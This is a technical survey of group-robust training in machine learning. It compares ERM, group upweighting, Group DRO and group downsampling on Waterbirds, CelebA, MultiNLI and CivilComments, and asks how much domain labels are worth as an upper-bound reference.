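# What domain annotations are worth in group-robust training: upweighting and downsampling with true labels as reference points

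## Groups, domain labels and the idea of a labelled upper bound

Group robustness research in machine learning aims to build classifiers that work on every recognisable part of their data, not just on average. The difficulty usually comes from a spurious correlation, in which some feature of the input accompanies the right answer in most of the training data but does not define it. A network can learn to rely on that feature, do well on an ordinary test, and then fail on the examples where the correlation does not hold. If somebody has recorded the feature for every training example, there are simple remedies, such as giving rare combinations of feature and answer more weight or discarding some of the common ones. These records are called domain labels, or domain annotations. Producing them takes work, so much research tries to do without them, and researchers usually compare the resulting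 methods with ones that use the labels.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on these pictures in the ordinary way, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

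The class is what the classifier predicts, here landbird or waterbird. The domain is a property that correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it, here the background. A group consists of all examples that share a class and a domain, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which break the usual link between class and background.

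"The ordinary way" is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ its class and ℓ a penalty for a bad prediction. The domain appears nowhere in this formula. Waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training images, so they supply about 1% of the terms in the sum, and a model can afford to get them wrong.

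Worst-group accuracy is the measure that exposes this. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, write it for an example with input X, class Y and domain D roughly as

WGA(f) = min over all groups (y, d) of P( f(X) = Y | Y = y, D = d ).

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately within each group. The accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. As Stromberg and colleagues point out, worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any change in the proportions of the groups. The bound may not hold if new kinds of picture appear within a group.

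Average accuracy can hide a model's failure on some groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of its ERM model on each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Weighting these by the number of training images in each group gives 97.3%, the average that papers on Waterbirds conventionally report. Weighting them by the number of test images instead gives about 86%, because the test set has half of each kind of bird on each background.

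### The four benchmarks

Most of the experiments on this question use the same four datasets. Their training sets break down as follows.

| Benchmark | Class | Examples by domain | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | on land: 3,498 | on water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | on land: 56 | on water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | women: 71,629 | men: 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond | women: 22,880 | men: 1,387 |
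| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments (coarse) | non-toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments (coarse) | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

Some papers mislabel the Waterbirds group counts. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, and the supplement to *ExMap* (2024) lists all four counts under the correct names. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) print the same four numbers but swap land and water.

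CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The classifier predicts whether the person has blond hair, and the domain is gender. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. In MultiNLI, the classifier reads a pair of sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The domain is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use these words when writing contradictions, and 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

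In CivilComments the task is to recognise toxic comments under online articles. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 448,000 comments, each with eight yes-or-no domain annotations for whether it mentions men, women, LGBTQ people, Christians, Muslims, another religion, Black people or White people. Pairing each identity with each class makes 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) scores a model by its lowest accuracy across the 16. ERM reaches 92.2% on average there and 56.0% on the worst group. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, cannot handle overlapping groups directly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on the four coarse groups in the table, whose domain label records only whether a comment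 mentions any of the identities.

The smallest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, the ERM model of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9%) and much better on entailment pairs with a negation word (80.4%), which are a smaller group. A group that breaks the pattern is not always small either. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group of CelebA, but they are the largest group in it.

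Small groups also make the accuracy estimates noisy. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so one more misclassified photograph lowers the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. If a classifier's true accuracy on the group is 90%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Many differences between published methods are no bigger than that.

### Four places where the labels can enter

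A domain label can do its work at four points, and papers differ in which of them they count.

During training, domain labels determine how much each example weighs, which examples to discard, or which group's loss to reduce. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of a trained network fixed and refits only the final linear classifier, on a smaller set of examples with domain labels. Model selection means choosing the learning rate, regularization strength and stopping time by the scores on a held-out validation set, which needs domain labels if the score is worst-group accuracy. Final scoring on the test set needs them too, because computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing each example's group.

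"Annotation-free" usually means only that training uses no domain labels. *Just Train Twice* trains without them, but Liu and colleagues state that they chose its settings on a labelled validation set. Most competing methods also use one. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) calls the small labelled set "critical" to the worst-group scores of such methods. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method in their comparison relied on one, and accuracy dropped sharply when they removed it. Even the ERM scores in *WILDS* come from models selected using domain information, according to a footnote in the paper.

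Kirichenko and colleagues mark the distinction in their results table, with one symbol for validation labels used only for tuning and another for those also used to fit the last layer. The convention has partly survived, and a results table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) still sorts methods by whether they leave group labels unused, tune with them, or train on them.

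Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. A method that skips the training set's group labels but tunes on the full validation set still uses a fifth of the group labels available for building the model. That fifth is also more useful than the rest, because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets. As a result, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warned that tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data. CelebA is closer to that situation, with 182 blond men among the 19,867 images in its validation set.

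### Two kinds of cost

People use "cost" to mean both the labour of producing domain labels and the accuracy lost by going without them. A labelling budget depends on both, but they are measured in different units and require different evidence.

The literature stresses the labour of labelling but gives few figures for it. Idrissi and colleagues call labelling every example "a costly human endeavour", and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls it "an arduous task". Yet the labels for three of the four benchmarks took almost no work to produce. The makers of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds themselves. For MultiNLI they searched the text for four words, and for CelebA they used an attribute already in the dataset. Experiments on these three can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses without labels, but they provide very little evidence about the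 labour of labelling.

CivilComments is the exception. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten people rated the toxicity of each of about 1.8 million comments, and more than a hundred people rated some of them. Only 450,000 comments also got identity labels, from questions such as which genders the comment refers to. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives the share as 22% of about two million. The project paid for ten toxicity ratings per comment but labelled identities in fewer than a quarter of the comments, which fits the complaint about expense but does not prove it. Labelling the 269,038 training comments with eight entries each takes about 2.15 million yes-or-no answers, not counting any checks.

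Group labels can also be collected for only some of the training examples, and *BARACK* (2022) is a method for this case. It did better than methods without group labels when between 1% and 33% of the examples had them. On CelebA, it did so with only 16 labelled examples per group, or 64 labels in a training set of 162,770. With more labels, its performance came closer to that of Group DRO trained with group labels for the whole training set.

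Someone has to know which property to label, and a count of labels does not reflect this. Liu and colleagues note that even a small labelled validation set requires the practitioner to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which may be hard outside a benchmark.

### The argument for a ceiling

A loss in accuracy has to be measured against a reference point. Liu and colleagues use Group DRO, which they describe as an "oracle method that upper bounds the performance we might expect" from methods trained without domain labels. A method in this role is a labelled reference. It is trained with the true domain labels, and its score is the target for other methods.

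The idea has a sound argument behind it. Take any procedure that learns from inputs and classes. Someone who has the domain labels as well can run exactly the same procedure and leave the labels in a drawer. Every classifier that is obtainable without the labels is therefore obtainable with them, and so

best WGA from (x, y, d) ≥ best WGA from (x, y).

This holds for any data and any network, provided both sides have the same examples, choice of models and computing power. It is certain but rather weak, because it concerns the best procedure, which nobody knows. The ceiling a paper reports is the score of a particular procedure, such as Group DRO or group upweighting (which weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group), and that procedure may not make the best use of the labels.

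Some methods that use group labels do worse than ERM. In *WILDS*, Group DRO improved on ERM for CivilComments, from 56.0% to 70.0%, but scored below ERM on the other nine datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those nine involve domains that are new at test time, and Group DRO was designed for shifts among groups already present in training. But Sagawa and colleagues also found that group upweighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, a benchmark that should suit it, and they describe inverse-size weights as heuristics.

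No single labelled method is best on every dataset. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the labelled method with the highest score was Group DRO on CelebA and MultiNLI, upweighting on CivilComments, and group downsampling on Waterbirds. Group downsampling randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Only the lead on MultiNLI is statistically clear. A method can also beat the labelled reference without group labels on the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds by retraining the last layer on group-labelled validation images, compared with the 91.4% they list for Group DRO.

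### What a comparison of published scores takes for granted

The ceiling argument alone does not justify treating the difference between two published scores as the value of domain labels. One further requirement is that the labels are correct, and Stromberg and colleagues doubt that they generally are in practice.

The labels also have to describe the right groups. *ExMap* includes a test on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the type of car, urban or country, correlates with two misleading cues, the background and another object in the picture. An ERM model lost 8.2 points of accuracy when only the background was unusual and 14.2 when only the object was. Last-layer retraining with labels for the background alone cut the background loss to 0.3 points but doubled the object loss to 29.2. Labels for the object alone did the reverse, leaving 0.5 points of object loss and 16.3 of background loss.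 With labels for both cues, the background loss was 4.6 points and the object loss was 5.4. Someone who defined the groups only by background would have seen a nearly perfect result. On pictures where both cues were unusual, however, labels for either cue helped a great deal, reducing the loss from 69.0 points to 33.2 with background labels and 19.1 with object labels.

The groups used in training can also match the evaluation groups only approximately. Sagawa and colleagues reran CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups. This was below the 86.7% it reached with the correct attribute, but far above the 37.8% that ERM reached with the same strong regularization. CivilComments has a built-in mismatch because Group DRO trains on four coarse groups and is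 scored on 16 finer ones.

Equal tuning is the assumption that fails most visibly. On Waterbirds, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the first experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, who trained it to convergence with standard settings. It reaches 72.6% in *Just Train Twice*, where Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group, and 85.5% in the wider search of Idrissi and colleagues. All three use the same dataset and network, and none uses domain labels to train ERM. The Group DRO reference also changes, from 91.4% in *Just Train Twice* to 87.1% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues did not run Group DRO on Waterbirds themselves but took the 91.4% from the original paper, where the method included an extra adjustment for small groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* still reports the 91.4%.

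### The share of the gap closed

To compare methods across datasets, Liu and colleagues express a method's gain as a fraction of the reference's gain:

share of the gap closed = (method − ERM) / (reference − ERM),

with worst-group accuracy in all three places. Suppose ERM scores 60%, the labelled reference 90% and an annotation-free method 84%. The method has gained 24 points out of a possible 30, so it has closed 80% of the gap. By this measure *Just Train Twice* closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, averaged over the four benchmarks.

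The fraction is convenient, but a problem with either endpoint affects it. If better tuning raised ERM's score in the example to 75% and the other two scores stayed the same, the same method would close 9 points out of 15, or 60%. If the reference scores below ERM, as Group DRO does on most of *WILDS*, the denominator is negative and the fraction is meaningless. A small denominator is nearly as bad. On Waterbirds, Group DRO leads ERM by 18.8 points in the scores Liu and colleagues report, but by 1.6 points in those of Idrissi and colleagues, whose Group DRO runs had a standard deviation of 3.4.

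## Group upweighting and the Group DRO experiments

Group upweighting, the simplest way to use domain labels in training, replaces the plain average that ERM minimizes with a weighted one,

(1/n) · Σᵢ w(gᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(g) = 1 / (m · p(g)).

Here gᵢ is the group of example i, m is the number of groups, and p(g) is the fraction of the training set in group g. The factor m only keeps the average weight at 1. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, so each image's weight is 1,198.75 divided by the size of its group.

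| Group | Images | Share of the ERM average | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 1,198.75 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 | 1,198.75 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 | 1,198.75 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 | 1,198.75 |

With group upweighting, the objective equals the average of the four group losses, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

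### Weighting the loss or sampling the groups

Picking a group at random for each draw, and then an example from that group, gives the same objective without reweighting the loss. The expected gradient is the same up to a constant, but the makeup of the batches differs. Sagawa and colleagues trained their image networks on batches of 128. An ordinary random batch of that size contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches contain none. With upweighting, the loss on each of these examples is multiplied by 21.4. Balanced sampling puts about 32 of them in every batch, each with a weight of 1, but draws them repeatedly from the same 56 photographs.

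An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, describe resampling and reweighting as statistically equivalent but find that resampling does better when training uses noisy gradients from small batches. They use small worked examples to explain the difference by the stability of the updates, and they observe it in regression and classification experiments. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also reports that the choice between weighting, repeating and discarding examples matters for the last layer of a small image network.

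Papers use "upweighting" for both weighting the loss and resampling the groups. Sagawa and colleagues define it with a weighted loss but trained their upweighted models by sampling each group with equal probability, so their upweighting results are for balanced sampling.

### How Group DRO moves the weights

Group DRO has no fixed weights. In symbols, its objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

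where θ stands for the parameters of the network and L_g is the average loss in group g. An equivalent form replaces the maximum over groups by a maximum over weightings q, where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the worst possible weighting puts everything on the worst group.

One could train at each step on whichever group is currently worst. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

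1. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η · ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η is 0.01, one group has a loss of 2 and the other three have losses of 0.1. If the losses stay constant, 100 updates per group raise the first group's weight to 0.69 and lower the others to 0.10 each. In practice, the network improves on the group with the large weight, so its loss falls, and the weights stop changing once the groups that still have weight have about equal losses. With η = 0, the weights stay fixed, and the procedure reduces to the previous section's balanced sampling with a smaller learning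 rate.

This example uses the equal starting weights and step size of 0.01 from *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies Group DRO to CT scans. The paper adds a penalty on unequal weights to keep the weight from collapsing onto a single hard group. In the limit of a very large penalty, the weights are equal, which amounts to group upweighting when the groups differ in size, although the paper describes this limit as ERM.

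The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which is not true for deep networks.

A low training loss on a tiny group may only mean that the network has memorized it. In a Group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for group size n_g and minimize

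max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }.

C is tuned on the validation set, where C = 2 scored best. At that value, the allowance is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the two groups count as equal only when the loss on the smaller group, waterbirds on land, is about 0.23 lower. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. With C = 4, the correction was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

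The same allowance would not change the best θ for ERM or upweighting, because it would only add a constant to the objective. In Group DRO, it is also one more setting that the experimenters tuned on validation images with group labels.

### Results with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues presented their experiments at ICLR 2020. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Later studies tuned the baselines more thoroughly, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

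The first runs followed standard practice, with a small ℓ2 penalty (an added loss for large parameter values) for the image networks and training to convergence. Training lasted 300 passes over Waterbirds, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI. Later runs used penalties 10,000 times larger on Waterbirds and 1,000 times larger on CelebA. Separate runs stopped early, after one pass for the image networks and three for BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set in percent, with ERM first and Group DRO second.

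| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no gain over standard |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. Nearly all the losses were close to zero, so Group DRO's weighting of them made little difference. The paper reports that Group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but its table shows a gain of 16.9 points on Waterbirds.

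Regularization made ERM worse on the image datasets. A network that cannot fit every example gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common ones instead of the rare ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. After a single training pass, the figures were 7.1% and 74.2%. So the domain labels helped little on CelebA and MultiNLI until the networks were kept from fitting every example, and on Waterbirds they helped far more afterwards.

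### ERM, upweighting and Group DRO side by side

Later papers quote the comparison that adds upweighting and a wider search. Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on each image dataset and stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. They tuned Group DRO's size adjustment at only one penalty strength, to limit the advantage of an extra setting. All three methods had the same labelled validation set, so the differences between them come from the use of group labels in training. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

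| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| Waterbirds | average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
| CelebA | worst group | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| CelebA | average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
| MultiNLI | worst group | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |
| MultiNLI | average | 82.8 (0.1) | 81.2 (0.1) | 81.4 (0.1) |

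On the two image datasets, most of Group DRO's gain over ERM comes from balancing the groups. Upweighting alone achieves 88% of that gain on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA. Group DRO leads upweighting by the remaining 3.4 and 5.6 points, or about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors if one treats the scores as independent. This lead is plausible but weakly supported. The standard errors also reflect only the sampling of test examples, not variation between training runs.

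On MultiNLI, by contrast, Group DRO leads upweighting by 12.9 points in worst-group accuracy, or six standard errors. Upweighting scored 1.6 points below ERM, less than one standard error. The safer reading is that upweighting had no effect on worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, a loss far outside the noise.

### Why upweighting can fall below ERM

Giving groups equal weight does not make their losses equal. For example, a model with one parameter θ might have a loss of θ² on one group and (θ − 1)² + 0.5 on a second, harder group, whose loss never falls below 0.5. Equal weighting leads to θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO leads to θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625. Equal weighting gives the lower average loss, which is what it minimizes, but the higher maximum.

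Inverse-size weights depend only on how many examples a group has, and size is a poor guide to difficulty on MultiNLI. The smallest group, entailment pairs with a negation word, gets a weight of 22.6. Neutral pairs with a negation word get 17.3, although they were the harder group for the ERM model of Liu and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group, so that the model fitted it extremely closely and did worse on the others. (They write "extremely low training accuracy" for the rare group, which makes sense only if they mean low training loss.) If each pass draws as many examples as the training set contains, three passes draw each of the rare group's 1,521 pairs about 68 times.

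Class balance may be another reason for the contrast with the image datasets. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* notes that MultiNLI is the only one of the four benchmarks whose classes are balanced from the start. Waterbirds are 23% of the Waterbirds training set and blond people 15% of CelebA, and group upweighting raises both to 50%. Some of its gain on images could therefore come from balancing the classes, which needs no domain labels and would not help on MultiNLI. The 2020 experiments did not measure the effect of class balancing separately.

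Heavy weights also make the result depend on very few examples. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting reduces the effective sample size. By the usual measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the weights for Waterbirds reduce it from 4,795 images to about 650.

Holstege and colleagues work out the best weight for a simple case. An outcome depends linearly on d features, and two groups differ only in their baseline, by an amount Δ. The minority makes up a share p_train of the n training examples and p_test of the test examples. The standard rule gives it a total weight of p_test. That choice minimizes the bias, but the variance is smallest when the minority keeps its natural weight, p_train. For large n, the best compromise is approximately

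p* = (p_test + κ · p_train) / (1 + κ), where κ = σ²(d + 1) / (n · Δ² · p_train · (1 − p_train))

and σ² is the variance of the noise. With a minority of 5% in training and 50% at test time, 499 features, and σ and Δ both equal to 1, the best total weight for the minority is 0.19 when n is 5,000 and 0.49 when n is 500,000. Inverse-size weights are thus right in the limit of unlimited data and too aggressive before that. The formula minimizes the average loss on the test mixture, however, so it does not give the weights with the best worst-group accuracy.

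### When some fixed weighting would be enough

In the two-group example, a weight of 1/4 on the easy group and 3/4 on the hard one leads to θ = 0.75, the Group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters and the sets of models and mixtures are convex and compact. The proof treats training as a game in which one player picks the model to make the loss small and the other picks the mixture of groups to make it large. Under these conditions it doesn't matter which player chooses first, so there is a model θ* and a mixture Q* such that neither player gains by changing its own choice. The model θ* is then a minimizer of the average loss on Q*, and training on Q* is the same as training with fixed group weights.

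This is of limited use because the right weights depend on the solution and can't be calculated from group sizes alone. Finding them means solving the worst-group problem in another form.

Without convexity, there may be no weights that reproduce the Group DRO solution. The counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues has two data points and a parameter θ between 0 and 1. One setting of θ gives a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, another gives the reverse, and a setting in between gives 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the middle setting, with a worst loss of 0.6. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, the middle setting has a weighted loss of 0.6, but one of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, because its only loss is on the point with the smaller weight. Every weighting therefore leads to one of those two settings, with a worst loss of 1.0.

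The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but not that they do fail on Waterbirds or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues add that, under some regularity conditions, the worst-group solution is still a stationary point of some weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. Gradient descent with the right weights could in principle converge to that solution, even though the loss is lower elsewhere. But the convergence proof for Group DRO also requires convexity, so the evidence for its advantage on deep networks is experimental.

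### One set of labels, several ceilings

Upweighting and Group DRO use the same domain labels, and either can serve as the labelled reference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, mention both in one sentence and call group-balanced training "a strong supervised baseline".

The choice changes the height of the ceiling. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, list both methods on all four benchmarks, with the better-tuned upweighting scores of Idrissi and colleagues. Group DRO is ahead by 3.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.6 on CelebA and 8.1 on MultiNLI, and upweighting is ahead by 2.0 on CivilComments. (The margins of error beside the first three Group DRO scores match the standard errors of the 2020 paper, though the caption describes them as variation over five random seeds.)

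In the same table, *Just Train Twice* scores 72.6% on MultiNLI and ERM 65.9%. *Just Train Twice* therefore closes 57% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO (77.7%), but 181% of the gap between ERM and upweighting (69.6%). A reader who sees only one of these percentages could conclude either that domain labels still help considerably on MultiNLI or that using them is worse than doing without them.

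Group DRO can do worse than ordinary training, as it does on most of *WILDS*. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports another case, from a language task where a model assigns codes and sub-codes to text. Standard Group DRO reduced the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. The paper's modified reweighting raised both by 1.13 points.

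### Learning the weights

If group sizes are a poor guide to the weights, one can try to learn the weights from held-out data. In this two-level problem, the inner level trains a model with the current weights, and the outer level adjusts them to reduce the model's loss on labelled held-out examples. Holstege and colleagues did this for the retrained last layer of a network, and the learned weights gave a statistically significant gain (at the 10% level) in 12 of 15 comparisons. They warn that the amount of computation can become a problem for a whole network, because each change of weights requires retraining the model and inverting a matrix of second derivatives.

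Two papers apply the two-level approach to the settings of Group DRO. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) targets the setting that limits how far the group weights can move from equal, which experimenters normally choose by training a separate model for each candidate value. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) similarly tunes Group DRO with deep networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Both methods would reduce the number of full training runs but still require held-out examples with group labels.

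Qiao and colleagues go further and give every example its own weight. They train a network by ERM on 90% of the training set and use the remaining 10%, without group labels, to refit the last layer. Half of the usual validation set, with group labels, serves as a target for adjusting the weights, and the other half is for model selection. To decide which weights to raise, they use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on the target examples would change if one training example counted slightly more:

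influence of example i = −∇L_target · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

The two gradients measure whether a step that helps example i also helps the target, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, corrects for the curvature of that loss. A negative influence means that increasing the example's weight should lower the target loss. The procedure refits the last layer, recomputes the influences with extra emphasis on high-loss groups, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

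The learned weights confirm that equal group totals are not the best choice. In the best models, the minority groups gained weight and the strongly correlated majority groups generally lost it, but the totals remained unequal. Weights also varied widely within each group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) finds a similar pattern on Waterbirds with a different weighting method. Images whose backgrounds lie near the boundary between land and water keep fairly high weights even when they belong to a majority group, which is not possible with a single weight per group.

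Qiao and colleagues' method, which uses no group labels for the training set, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 78.5% on MultiNLI and 71.7% on CivilComments. It beat the listed Group DRO scores on every benchmark except CelebA, but its average was only half a point higher, at 82.5% against 82.0%.

The evidence is weaker for full-network training. Qiao and colleagues also ran MAPLE, an older method that learns a weight for each example while training the whole network. To save computation, MAPLE leaves out H and compares only the two gradients. It scored 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, close to Group DRO, but 72.7% on MultiNLI and 64.1% on CivilComments, 5.0 and 5.9 points below Group DRO. Leaving H out of Qiao and colleagues' own last-layer method lowered its scores by 0.7 to 5.4 points, so part of MAPLE's shortfall may come from the approximation rather than from learning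 weights for a full network.

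## Group downsampling and networks that fit every example

Group downsampling uses the same domain labels as upweighting, but discards examples instead of weighting them. It randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest one, then trains on the remaining examples with the unweighted loss. In Waterbirds it keeps all 56 waterbirds on land, along with 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, 56 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

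Group downsampling can work much better than upweighting for large networks trained until they fit every example, even when it discards 95% of the data. For some other models, discarding that much data is a poor way to use expensive labels.

### The same objective with unlimited data

Stromberg and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective when data are unlimited. With m groups, each making up a share p(g) of the data, the expected loss under upweighting is

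Σ_g p(g) · [1/(m · p(g))] · E[ℓ | g] = (1/m) · Σ_g E[ℓ | g].

Downsampling changes each group's share of the data from p(g) to 1/m. Because it discards examples at random within each group, the distribution inside the group stays the same, and so does E[ℓ | g]. The expected loss is therefore (1/m) · Σ_g E[ℓ | g], the same as with upweighting. The two losses are equal for every model, so they have the same minimizers. This holds for any loss function and any number of classes or domains.

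### What the discarded examples are worth

With limited data, the two methods estimate this objective with different precision. Suppose the loss of a fixed model has the same variance s² within every group. The average loss over the n_g examples of a group then has variance s²/n_g, and the mean of the m group averages has variance (s²/m²) · Σ_g 1/n_g. A balanced sample of N equally weighted examples would have variance s²/N. Upweighted data are therefore worth

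N_eff = m² / Σ_g (1/n_g)

equally weighted examples. This is the effective sample size already mentioned for Waterbirds, where it comes to 652, compared with 224 after downsampling.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Effective size, upweighted | Examples left after downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 652 | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 20,161 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 27,771 | 9,126 (4.4%) |
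| CivilComments (coarse) | 269,038 | 104,852 | 50,924 (18.9%) |

By this measure, downsampling wastes between half and three quarters of the usable information. On Waterbirds, it makes the standard error of the balanced loss 1.7 times as large as upweighting does. But both methods use the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so the loss on that group is equally noisy under both. Unlimited photographs of the other three groups would raise the effective size under upweighting only from 652 to 16 × 56 = 896.

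Downsampling also adds noise because each random draw keeps different landbirds. Averaging over several draws reduces this noise. In experiments on last-layer retraining, Stromberg and colleagues found significantly higher variance for methods based on downsampling than for methods based on upweighting, as the calculation predicts.

### Weights that wear off

The calculation assumes that the weights affect the trained model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that this effect fades in networks that can classify every training example correctly. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed the predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the network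 classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

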